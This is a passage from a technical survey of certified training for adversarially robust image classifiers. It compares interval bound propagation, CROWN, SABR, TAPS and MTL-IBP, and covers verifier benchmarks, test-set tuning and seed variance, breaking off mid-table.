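The small undecided share understates the harm from verification, because much of that harm comes from training the networks to satisfy an IBP bound, which lowers their standard accuracy. Adversarial training, which has no such bound to satisfy, lowers standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 2.60 points at 2/255 and 12.56 points at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the drop is 1.18 points, compared with 11.99 for MTL-IBP.

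The contrast is sharpest at 8/255. The PGD-trained and MTL-IBP networks have almost the same accuracy under attack, 35.93% and 36.02%, but the PGD-trained network's standard accuracy is 24 points higher. EDAC, a stronger adversarial method, reaches 42.48% under attack with similar standard accuracy. However, the verifier fails on the adversarially trained networks, as it did at 2/255, so the EDAC network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere up to 42.48%. The MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy is between 35.41% and 36.02%.

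The undecided share is small only because Mao and colleagues used a complete verifier with a long time limit. They also ran two incomplete verifiers on the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 2/255. The table shows the percentage of test images that each verifier certified.

| Training | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB, up to 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
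| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

The MTL-IBP network has a gap of about 78 points when verified with IBP, and looks almost useless. When verified with MN-BaB, its gap is 14 points and it has the highest certified accuracy of the three. The IBP-trained network gains less than two points from MN-BaB because training had already fitted it to the simpler IBP bound. MTL-IBP's advantage therefore depends on long verification runs. Mao and colleagues needed about 10 hours to train the network and 75 hours to verify it on the test set.

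Switching to another complete verifier changed very little. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MN-BaB and a second verifier, OVAL, both certified the same 6,436 of the 10,000 test images, and only 15 others were certified by one but not the other. The two programs use the same principles, so their agreement doesn't rule out a different approach certifying more.

The networks also tend to fail on the same images. At 8/255, all six certified training methods failed to certify 5,206 of the images, whereas we would expect only 766 such images if the methods failed independently. All six certified 2,268 images, compared with an expected 18. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty. But the methods all use IBP and the same architecture, which may explain some of the shared failures.

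### Retuning the baselines

Rerunning competing methods takes a lot of computing time, so papers on certified training often copy those methods' results from earlier publications. The compared methods may then differ in verifier, time limit and tuning effort as well as in training loss. Mao and colleagues reran the methods with a common training schedule and verifier and tuned each one separately.

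Mao and colleagues also corrected how existing code handled batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values using statistics of the current batch. Some implementations used different statistics for different parts of the loss in the same training step. They strengthened the penalty on large weights because many published settings overfitted the training data.

Most methods improved, and the older ones often gained more. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose from a published 52.85% to 55.99%, while MTL-IBP's rose from 63.24% to 64.41%, so MTL-IBP's lead shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 points. On MNIST at 0.3, the lead of the best newer method over IBP shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 points, or 15 images.

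Part of the published progress therefore came from differences in effort. In one case, Mao and colleagues could roughly separate the effect of tuning from that of better code. IBP's published certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and further tuning raised this to 93.80%. They warn against generalising from this case because the corrected code also permits settings that the old code did not.

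Retuning can also raise one kind of accuracy while lowering the other. Retuning MTL-IBP raised its certified accuracy at 2/255 by 1.17 points but lowered its standard accuracy from the published 80.11% to 78.82%.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Kaulen and colleagues argue that certified training methods should be compared by their Pareto fronts rather than by a single pair of accuracies per method. A method's Pareto front contains the results for which neither standard nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. Nearly every method has settings that raise certified accuracy while lowering standard accuracy, so designers who report a single pair can pick the one that compares best with earlier work.

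To find the fronts, they used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. They tuned all the settings together, including the learning rate, the training radius and the length of each training phase. They ran three searches of 100 trials each for every benchmark. The searches excluded extreme trade-offs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, a network needed at least 60% standard and 40% certified accuracy.

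Complete verification of every trial would have taken too long, so Kaulen and colleagues scored networks during the search with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. They then ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on a selection of the best configurations, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The search could have missed good networks, because the faster methods can give a much lower certified accuracy than the final verification. For example, the MTL-IBP network in CTBENCH has a certified accuracy of 23.31% with CROWN-IBP and 64.41% with MN-BaB.

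Even so, the search improved on most published results:

- **CIFAR-10, 2/255:** Only SABR and MTL-IBP reached the joint front of all methods. SABR was generally better at high standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of standard accuracy over its best published result.
- **CIFAR-10, 8/255:** IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contributed to the joint front. The two older methods were best at higher standard accuracy, and the two newer ones at higher certified accuracy. The differences were modest throughout.
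- **Tiny ImageNet, 1/255:** SABR was again better at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. MTL-IBP improved on earlier results by about two points in both.

At 8/255, MTL-IBP appeared in CTBENCH to keep almost six points more standard accuracy than IBP, a method from 2018, at nearly equal certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found a much smaller difference after tuning both methods across the whole trade-off. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, while the newer methods have a clear advantage at smaller radii.

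### Tuning on the test set

All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in the field commonly tune their methods on the test set. If they try hundreds of settings and keep the ones with the best test scores, some of those settings will suit the test images by luck and be less accurate on new ones. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the CTBENCH results have this problem, and so do their own main results, because they followed the usual practice to keep the comparison fair.

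To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using 20% of the training images for validation and keeping the test set for the final evaluation. At both radii, every front tuned on the validation set was strictly worse than the corresponding front tuned on the test set. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

The networks in the repeated searches may have been trained on only the remaining 80% of the training images, which would have made them somewhat less accurate and would explain some of the difference. The direction of the bias is still clear, but its size may vary between methods. A method with more adjustable settings has more chances to fit the test images, which would favour SABR and MTL-IBP over plain IBP.

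A fairer evaluation needn't take more computing time. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, the fronts stayed the same. Total time at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. The images that take longest to verify therefore have little effect on the ranking of the methods.

### Variation between random seeds

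Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found that certified accuracy can vary dramatically between networks trained with identical settings but different random seeds. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST this way, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

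The networks had nearly identical standard accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but at ε = 0.007 their certified accuracy averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second dataset, of Mars images used to detect frost, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. No improvement exceeded 9.85 points, and they concluded that many such results are unconvincing.

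That conclusion doesn't carry over to certified training. Le and Cao trained their networks with ordinary cross-entropy on unperturbed images, so nothing in the training controlled the robustness margin. They also chose radii at which certified accuracy was changing fast, with the average on MNIST falling from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. A network with certified radii 17% above average would therefore have a certified accuracy of roughly 82% at 0.007, and one with radii 12% below average would have roughly 22%. These radii are far smaller than the 0.1 and 0.3 used to evaluate certified training on MNIST.

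Direct measurements on certified networks show much less variation. Mao and colleagues ran each of their six certified training methods with three seeds on all five benchmarks. The standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.03 and 0.68 points. Three runs are too few to estimate any one of these deviations well, but all 30 would probably not be this small if certified training varied as much between seeds as ordinary training does.

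Variation of this size still matters when the differences between methods are small. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% and IBP 55.32%, a difference many times larger than the variation between seeds. The averages for MTL-IBP, STAPS and SABR were within 0.4 points of each other, so their order could easily change with new seeds. At 8/255, five of the six methods averaged between 34.89% and 35.32%, with standard deviations of up to 0.62 points, so a claimed gain in certified accuracy of a few tenths of a point there needs several seeds to support it.

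### What verifiers still leave undecided

In CTBENCH, at most a few percent of images were undecided for any certified network. More recent networks are harder to verify. For VNN-COMP 2026, Kaulen proposed a benchmark called "Challenging Certified Training", based on six networks trained with MTL-IBP, three of them CNN7 networks and three wider versions. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 cases timed out.

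The table gives the accuracies and timeouts that Ladner and colleagues report, in percent. A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so verification ends immediately, and the timeouts should all be correctly classified images. The last column shows the timeouts as a share of the gap between standard and certified accuracy.

| Network | Standard | Certified | Undecided | Undecided share of gap |
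|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, CNN7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 18% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 30% |

At 8/255, the verifier still accounts for very little of the gap. At 2/255, the images it leaves undecided make up more than half of the gap for the wide network, compared with 23% for the CTBENCH network.

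These results can't establish which of the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 is more robust, because the ranges for their true robust accuracy overlap. The range is 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard CNN7 and 60.28% to 74.61% for the wide network. The wide network has lower certified accuracy but may be more robust, and a faster verifier could reverse their ranking by certified accuracy.

Kaulen chose 60 of the 60,000 cases for the competition, ten per network. He sampled them by how long α,β-CROWN had taken: 12 cases solved within 10 seconds, 12 that took 10 to 100 seconds, 18 that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and 18 that had timed out. By design, α,β-CROWN had already solved 42 of the 60. The other 18 are hard for α,β-CROWN but not necessarily for every verifier. The competition allowed six hours for the benchmark, an average of six minutes per case, so some of the slower cases were also at risk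 of timing out.

α,β-CROWN came first in the main part of the competition, solving 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94%) across all 24 benchmarks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Many of the benchmarks involve much smaller networks or different properties, so this success rate doesn't apply to certified image classifiers.

The competition also checks for wrong answers, which programming errors or rounding can cause even in a verifier that is sound in theory. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for fourth-placed NeuralSAT, and 58 for nnenum. A published certified accuracy is a true lower bound only if the verifier made no such errors on the images it certified.

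## Why can training on a tighter bound lower certified accuracy?

MTL-IBP, SABR and the other leading methods in CTBENCH train on interval bounds, the loosest in common use, and use tighter bounds only for verification. One reason is that tighter bounds need more memory. Another is that training on a tighter bound often lowers certified accuracy, even when it fits in memory. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tried to explain this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*.

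### Five bounds on the same network

Jovanović and colleagues compared IBP with four tighter bounds. CROWN is the linear relaxation described earlier, and DeepZ is a similar relaxation that gives both lines around an unstable ReLU the same slope. hBox tracks linear layers and stable ReLUs exactly but bounds each unstable ReLU by an interval. The fourth is CROWN-IBP, which they used without the IBP loss that is usually mixed in during training.

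Each bound was first used to certify the same ordinarily trained MNIST network at 100 radii from 0 to 0.07. The area under the curve of certified accuracy was 3.36 for CROWN, an average certified accuracy of 48% over these radii, and 0.73 for IBP, an average of about 10%. A network of the same architecture was then trained on each bound and certified with that bound at ε = 0.3.

| Bound | Area on the fixed network | Certified accuracy after training on the bound |
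|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP alone | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Ranking the methods by certified accuracy almost reverses their ranking by tightness. The IBP result is the best of ten random seeds, but the average was 86.1%, so the choice of seed explains little of the difference. IBP also stayed at least 15 points ahead of CROWN on this network when Jovanović and colleagues changed the initialisation, learning rate, optimiser, weight penalty or amount of training data. In six comparisons on four datasets, a tighter bound beat IBP only once, by 0.7 points.

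The MNIST comparison is fairer than the CIFAR-10 one because every method trained for 200 epochs on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached 29.0% certified accuracy and the tighter bounds reached between 20.0% and 24.3%, while CROWN ran out of memory. But IBP trained for 3,200 epochs, while DeepZ and hBox trained for 240 and used random projections to estimate their bounds.

The verifier could also account for part of the difference. The CROWN-trained MNIST network had an accuracy of 84.3% under attack, 14 points above its certified accuracy, so a complete verifier might have certified many more images. Balauca, Müller and colleagues checked this on a smaller network, CNN3, in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). They ran the complete verifier MN-BaB after every kind of training. At ε = 0.3, certified accuracy was 77.23% with IBP training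 and 66.69% with CROWN training. MN-BaB left less than 0.05% of the images undecided in each case, so the CROWN-trained network was in fact less robust.

With hBox, the problem must be that training fails to find good weights. hBox is never looser than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. When Jovanović and colleagues applied hBox to the IBP-trained network, it certified 86.8% of the images. Training on hBox directly reached only 83.7%, even though better weights existed. The same argument doesn't work for CROWN, which can be looser than IBP on some networks.

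### Jumps in the loss

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and uses the slope of the loss to predict the effect of each step. Jovanović and colleagues point out that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly, a jump that can't be predicted from the slope.

A network that outputs 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable parameter, has a true minimum of 1 for any w up to 1. If w is slightly negative, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a flat line, and its bound on the output is exactly 1. If w is slightly positive, CROWN switches to a line with slope 1, and its bound is w. Moving w from −0.01 to 0.01 therefore lowers the bound from 1 to 0.01, although the true minimum hasn't changed. The bound's gradient with respect to w is zero at −0.01, so it doesn't reflect the coming drop. IBP's bound is 1 at both values of w.

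hBox has jumps where a ReLU becomes stable. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), which is always zero. While the unit is unstable, hBox bounds the two copies separately and gets −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 the unit is always active, the copies cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. But an optimiser at w = 0.9 that tries to raise the bound will lower w, moving away from the jump. IBP's bound stays at −2 beyond w = 1, which is looser but continuous.

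To test whether jumps do harm, Jovanović and colleagues added them to IBP. They widened the intervals before each ReLU by an amount that repeatedly grew and then dropped back to zero as the bounds changed. This let them vary the number of jumps while keeping the tightness roughly the same. With a maximum widening of 2, certified accuracy on MNIST was 78.3% with the fewest jumps, 68.0% with 100 times as many, and 24.9% with 300 times as many. Always widening the intervals by the full amount, which loosens the bounds but causes no jumps, gave 73.4%, so the tighter bounds improved certified accuracy only when there were few jumps.

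### Sensitivity and smoothness

DeepZ has no jumps, yet training on it gave the lowest certified accuracy in the table. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to *sensitivity*, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The upper line around an unstable ReLU has slope u/(u − l), and both l and u depend on the weights of earlier layers. CROWN and DeepZ therefore multiply and add many such fractions.

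One way to measure a bound's sensitivity is to move the first-layer weights along a straight line and see how the bound changes. IBP's bounds are piecewise linear along this line. DeepZ's and CROWN's are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For a five-layer network with 400 units per layer, the upper limit on the degree is about 1.4 trillion. Actual networks may be far below this limit, but functions of high degree can have many local minima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

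In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues measured the smoothness of the loss while training networks on CIFAR-10 and slowly raising the perturbation radius to 8/255. At the start, tighter relaxations gave lower training losses, as expected: 0.85 with DeepZ's relaxation, 1.20 with CROWN-IBP and 1.64 with IBP. At the end, IBP had the lowest test error, 73.19%, compared with 73.91% for DeepZ's relaxation and 75.82% for CROWN-IBP. While the radius was rising, the losses of the two tighter methods varied much more along the gradient direction than IBP's, and their gradients changed more from one step to the next.

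Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the slopes of the lines. They prove an upper limit on how much the gradient can change in one step. Two of the limit's three terms depend on the slope of the final linear bound with respect to the input. IBP uses only flat lines, so its final bound has zero slope and both terms are zero.

They then designed a tighter bound with more zero slopes. Training with it started at the same loss as CROWN-IBP but ended with a test error of 70.92%, lower than that of IBP. Jovanović and colleagues modified existing bounds, but none of their versions beat IBP. For example, always using the lower line with slope 1 removes CROWN's jump between lines but creates another jump at the point where a unit becomes inactive. Removing that jump too makes the bound very loose.

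### How IBP training reshapes the weights

Tightness depends on the network as well as the bounding method, so training can change the weights in ways that raise the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius, which Mao and colleagues call *propagation tightness*.

Suppose two hidden units both equal x and the output is ax − bx, with a = 3 and b = 2. The output is x, so its exact radius is ε. IBP adds the two contributions and gets 5ε, so the propagation tightness is 0.2. Reducing the IBP radius by gradient descent lowers a and b at the same rate until a = 1 and b = 0. The output is still x, but IBP is now exact. If we instead reduce the exact radius, a falls and b rises until both are 2.5. The output is then constant, so its exact radius is zero, but the IBP radius is still 5ε.

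A bound's tightness on an ordinary network is a poor guide to its tightness on a network trained with it. On the MNIST network that Jovanović and colleagues trained with IBP, IBP certified 86.8% of the images, while one of CROWN and DeepZ certified only 12.4% and the other 46.7%. On the network trained with CROWN, IBP certified none. According to Melis and colleagues, Mao and colleagues found that IBP training improves propagation tightness, while other training methods don't.

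High propagation tightness leaves the network less freedom to fit the data, which lowers standard accuracy. For example, a two-layer linear network with no zero weights can't compute both the sum and the difference of two inputs if its propagation tightness is 1. Each hidden unit would have to contribute positively to three of the four input–output connections and negatively to the fourth, but the product of its four contributions is always positive. The network can avoid this by setting some weights to zero so that each input has its own hidden units, but it then has fewer units to share between inputs.

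### Small radii and ℓ2 perturbations

IBP's advantage mostly disappears at small radii. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, Jovanović and colleagues report 89.5% certified accuracy for a fully connected network trained with IBP, 91.6% with CROWN and 92.5% with DeepZ. On their convolutional network, the three methods are within 0.4 points of each other.

Mao and colleagues found similar results for CNN7 in CTBENCH. CROWN-IBP had higher certified accuracy than IBP at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 (57.11% compared with 55.99%) and at 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet (22.14% compared with 19.82%), but lower certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (32.59% compared with 35.28%). Some of that deficit may be due to tuning, since CROWN-IBP was among the methods on the joint Pareto front at 8/255 in the wider search by Kaulen and colleagues.

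A likely reason is that a smaller radius leaves fewer ReLUs unstable, and only unstable ReLUs have the slopes that make the CROWN and DeepZ losses sensitive. IBP still restricts the weights even when every ReLU is stable.

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found that DeepZ's relaxation also gave better results than the looser bounds for ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured robustness with a strong attack, so their results don't show how many images a verifier can certify.

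### Smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise

If jumps and local minima are the problem, smoothing the loss should help the tighter bounds. Balauca and colleagues tested this with Gaussian loss smoothing, which replaces the loss at weights θ by its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[ L(θ + noise) ]

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The smoothed loss provably has no jumps, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast, and its local minima are provably less sharp. In the earlier example with output 1 + ReLU(x + w), noise with σ = 0.1 makes CROWN's sudden drop at w = 0 gradual. The smoothed bound is about 0.85 at w = −0.1 and 0.27 at w = 0.1, so an optimiser can detect the drop before reaching it. If σ is too large, the loss becomes almost flat and useful minima disappear too.

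Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues used two approximations:

- **PGPE** (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) adds random noise to the weights and also subtracts it, then compares the two losses. It repeats this in 128 random directions to estimate the slope of the smoothed loss. It needs no gradient of the bound, so it doesn't have to store the large coefficient matrices for backpropagation.
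- **RGS** (randomized gradient smoothing) averages the ordinary gradients at two noisy copies of the weights.

The table shows certified accuracy on CNN3, which has only 5,000 to 7,000 weights. Balauca and colleagues use the name DeepPoly for CROWN.

| Benchmark | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
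| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beat IBP on all four benchmarks. But IBP lost three to four points when trained with PGPE, presumably because PGPE explores only 128 directions at a time. CROWN with PGPE beat ordinary IBP training only at the two smaller radii, and hBox and CROWN-IBP didn't beat it on any benchmark. The PGPE runs started from an adversarially trained network, which may have helped them.

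RGS raised CROWN's certified accuracy further, to 91.88% on MNIST at 0.1 and 41.14% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It also works on larger networks. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with the CNN7 figures from CTBENCH.

| Network | Weights | Training | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 0.28 million | IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| CNN5 | 0.28 million | MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
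| CNN5 | 0.28 million | CROWN | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| CNN5 | 0.28 million | CROWN with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | MTL-IBP | 70.60% | 56.36% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | CROWN with RGS | 72.64% | 59.34% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% |

On CNN5, CROWN was already 7.8 points ahead of IBP without smoothing, and RGS added less than two points, enough to overtake MTL-IBP on the same network. With RGS, the CROWN-trained CNN5-L also had higher certified accuracy than an IBP-trained CNN7 with 14 times as many weights, although MTL-IBP on CNN7 was five points ahead.

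It isn't clear that RGS works by removing jumps. In the example with one ReLU, the slope of CROWN's bound is 0 to the left of the jump and 1 to the right, so at w = 0 RGS estimates a slope of 0.5 on average, while the smoothed bound falls at a rate of about 3.5. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps. A general effect of adding noise doesn't fully explain the benefit either, because RGS lowered IBP's certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.1 from 91.23% to 90.46%. RGS may help CROWN mainly by reducing the effect of local minima.

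At larger radii, RGS didn't make CROWN better than IBP. On CNN5 at 8/255, CROWN with RGS reached 25.25%, while IBP reached 29.12%. Continuing training from the IBP-trained weights with CROWN and RGS gave 29.25%, and some of this small gain may come from longer training.

PGPE is also slow. One MNIST run on CNN3 took 304 GPU hours, and some experiments took more than a week on eight GPUs. RGS is up to 40 times faster and takes only twice as long as ordinary CROWN training. Even so, Balauca and colleagues could not train CNN7, because CROWN's bounds for it required too much computation.

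### Is IBP better, or only cheaper?

IBP has an advantage at large radii that doesn't come from using less memory. On the small MNIST networks, CROWN fitted in memory but still gave lower certified accuracy than IBP at ε = 0.3. Balauca and colleagues say it is unknown whether jumps, lack of smoothness and sensitivity are the only causes. They suspect that large radii leave so many ReLUs unstable that a network needs IBP's strong restrictions to be certifiable. On CNN5 at 8/255, however, only 0.68% of the images were undecided after training with CROWN and RGS. The network was mostly vulnerable to actual attacks, so a better verifier would hardly have helped.

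The evidence suggests that the main reason to use IBP at small radii is that it takes less compute. CROWN gave better results than IBP on CNN5 even with ordinary gradients, and RGS increased its advantage. But these experiments don't show whether CROWN would keep that advantage on CNN7 or beat MTL-IBP there.

One way to benefit from tighter bounds with less computation is to use them only early in training. The usual version of CROWN-IBP starts with CROWN-IBP bounds and gradually shifts to IBP. In experiments by Jovanović and colleagues on MNIST at ε = 0.3, this raised the certified accuracy of a fully connected network from 74.0% with IBP to 77.9%, but lowered that of a convolutional network from 86.8% to 86.6%.

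More recent work has mostly kept IBP. Mao et al. wrote in CTBENCH (2025) that intervals were still the most effective approximation for training, and according to Melis et al., the leading methods still used them in 2026.

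## How do training methods trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy?

The leading methods keep IBP but reduce its influence on the weights, either by computing interval bounds over a smaller region or by mixing them with the result of an attack. Each method has a setting that controls this influence. Increasing it makes the network easier to verify but less free to fit the data.

### Plain IBP training

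IBP training puts the interval bounds into the cross-entropy loss. If m_i is the lower bound on the correct class's lead over rival i, the loss for one input is

L_IBP = log(1 + Σ e^(−m_i))

The toy network has one rival class, and IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the lead at ε = 1, so the IBP loss is log(1 + e^0.5), or 0.974. The true worst-case lead is 0.5, which gives a loss of only 0.474.

In a deep network the difference can be very large. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. If each of CNN7's seven layers widened them tenfold and each of the six ReLU steps in between halved them, a radius of 8/255 at the input would become about 4,900 at the logits. The loss would then depend almost entirely on the width of the intervals and hardly at all on whether the network classifies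 the image correctly.

Gowal and colleagues therefore started with a radius of zero and raised it gradually. Kaulen and colleagues report that this "ramp-up" took hundreds of epochs. Gowal and colleagues also mixed in the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image:

L = κ L_clean + (1 − κ) L_IBP

Kaulen and colleagues describe lowering κ from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up, so that the network learns first to classify and then to satisfy the bounds.

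Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule in 2021 with an initialisation that stops the intervals from growing from layer to layer. If each neuron has n inputs and Gaussian weights with standard deviation s, a linear layer multiplies the interval radius by about 0.8ns. A ReLU then halves the radius on average if the interval centres are spread evenly around zero. To keep the radius constant, 0.4ns must equal 1, so s = 2.5/n. With the more common choice of s = √(2/n) and 576 inputs per neuron, each linear layer and its ReLU would together multiply the radius by about 13.5.

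Shi and colleagues also added batch normalisation and a penalty that stabilises early training. Later methods have kept all three changes. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues train for one epoch at ε = 0, raise the radius over the next 120 epochs and stop after 240, whereas Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200.

### Why an overstated loss lowers standard accuracy

Müller and colleagues split each IBP bound into the lead at the centre of its interval and the radius of the interval:

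m_i = c_i − r_i

Gradient descent can lower the loss by raising c_i, which improves accuracy, or by reducing the radius r_i. The radius is computed from the absolute values of the weights, so reducing it usually means shrinking weights that the network needs to tell the classes apart. If IBP overestimates the radius, training shrinks these weights more than robustness requires.

A small example shows how this can reduce standard accuracy. We give the toy network two trainable parameters, a and b, so that class A's score exceeds class B's by b − a|x|, and train it on three inputs with ε = 1. Input 0 belongs to class A, and inputs −3 and 3 belong to class B. With the original values, a = 1 and b = 1.5, the robustness margin is 0.5 at all three inputs.

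No values of a and b let IBP certify all three inputs. Around 3 or −3, only one hidden unit is active, so IBP is exact and certifies the input if 2a is greater than b. Around 0, both units are unstable, and IBP certifies the input only if b is greater than 2a.

The table gives the total loss over the three inputs for the original network and for one that ignores its input and always predicts class B.

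| Network | Correct | True worst-case loss | IBP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1.5 | 3 of 3 | 1.42 | 1.92 |
| a = 0, b = −0.69 | 2 of 3 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

The true worst-case loss is clearly lower for the robust network, but the IBP loss is slightly lower for the one that ignores its input. The IBP loss depends only on 2a − b, so a network with a = 1 and b = 1.31, which classifies all three inputs correctly, also has a loss of 1.91. But certified training usually penalises large weights, and even a tiny penalty would make a = 0 the better solution.

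### SABR: intervals over a smaller box

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced, computes interval bounds over a small box inside the ball. It chooses the box as follows:

1. Run a PGD attack and keep the perturbed input x* with the highest loss.
2. Set the radius of the box to τ = λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Use x* as the centre of the box, or the nearest point to it at which the whole box fits inside the ball.
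4. Run IBP on the box and put the resulting bounds into the cross-entropy.

In the toy network at ε = 1, suppose the attack finds x* = 1 and λ is 0.25. The centre moves to 0.75, and the box runs from 0.5 to 1. There, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is zero, so the lead is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. This equals the true margin, and the loss is 0.474.

The result stays exact until λ reaches 0.5, where the box first touches zero. Above that, both units are unstable and the bound is 1.5 − 2λ, which falls to 0.3 at λ = 0.6 and to −0.5, the ordinary IBP bound, at λ = 1. At λ = 0, the box shrinks to a single point and SABR becomes adversarial training.

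Shrinking the box often reduces the error more than proportionally. Suppose a ReLU's input interval is centred on −1 with a radius of 4. The input then runs from −5 to 3 and the output from 0 to 3, a radius of 1.5. Halving the input radius to 2 reduces the output radius to 0.5, and halving the input radius again to 1 makes the output exactly zero. Müller and colleagues proved that the average output radius grows faster than the input radius if negative centres are more common than positive ones. They observed this pattern in trained networks, which tend to have more inactive than active ReLUs.

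SABR's bound holds only on the small box, so it doesn't guarantee robustness on the rest of the ball. For example, the toy network is not robust at ε = 2, but a PGD attack that starts at x = 0 stays there. With λ = 0.25, SABR then uses the box from −0.5 to 0.5 and gets a bound of 0.5, although the true margin over the whole ball is −0.5.

### TAPS and STAPS: intervals for the early layers only

TAPS divides the network instead of the ball. It runs IBP on the early layers to get a box that contains all their possible outputs, then uses an attack on the later layers to search the box for the point with the highest loss. Melis and colleagues explain that these two steps have opposite errors. The box usually includes values that no input produces, which can make the loss too high, and the attack may miss the worst point in the box, which makes the loss too low.

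Suppose the early layers have one output, u, between 0 and 1. The later layers copy u into two units and compute a lead of 0.5 plus one copy minus the other, so the lead is always 0.5. IBP treats the copies as independent, so its lower bound on the lead is −0.5. Any attack must use the same value of u for both copies, so it finds a lead of 0.5.

TAPS doesn't help with the toy network, because the error arises in the early layers. IBP's bounds allow both hidden units to output 1 at once, and an attack on the resulting box finds that impossible combination, which gives a margin of −0.5. STAPS avoids this by starting from a SABR box. With the box from 0.5 to 1, it finds the true margin of 0.5.

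Both methods are slow because they run a separate attack for each class. Melis and colleagues give formulas for the time per batch. If the early layers take half the time of an ordinary training step and the attack has eight steps, TAPS takes 46 times as long as ordinary training on ten classes, and SABR takes ten times as long. For 200 classes and a one-step attack, TAPS takes 201 times as long and SABR takes three times as long.

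### CC-IBP and MTL-IBP: mixing an attack with a bound

The simplest way to reduce the influence of IBP is to compute both an attack and an IBP bound over the whole ball and average them. De Palma describes two versions, in which the weight α is between 0 and 1. CC-IBP mixes the leads and then computes the loss:

L_CC = L( (1 − α) × leads under attack + α × IBP bounds )

MTL-IBP computes the two losses and then mixes them:

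L_MTL = (1 − α) L_attack + α L_IBP

In the toy network at ε = 1, the attack finds a lead of 0.5 and the IBP bound is −0.5. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP mixes these into a lead of 0.4. The table compares the results with those for the other losses.

| Loss | Lead or bound | Loss value |
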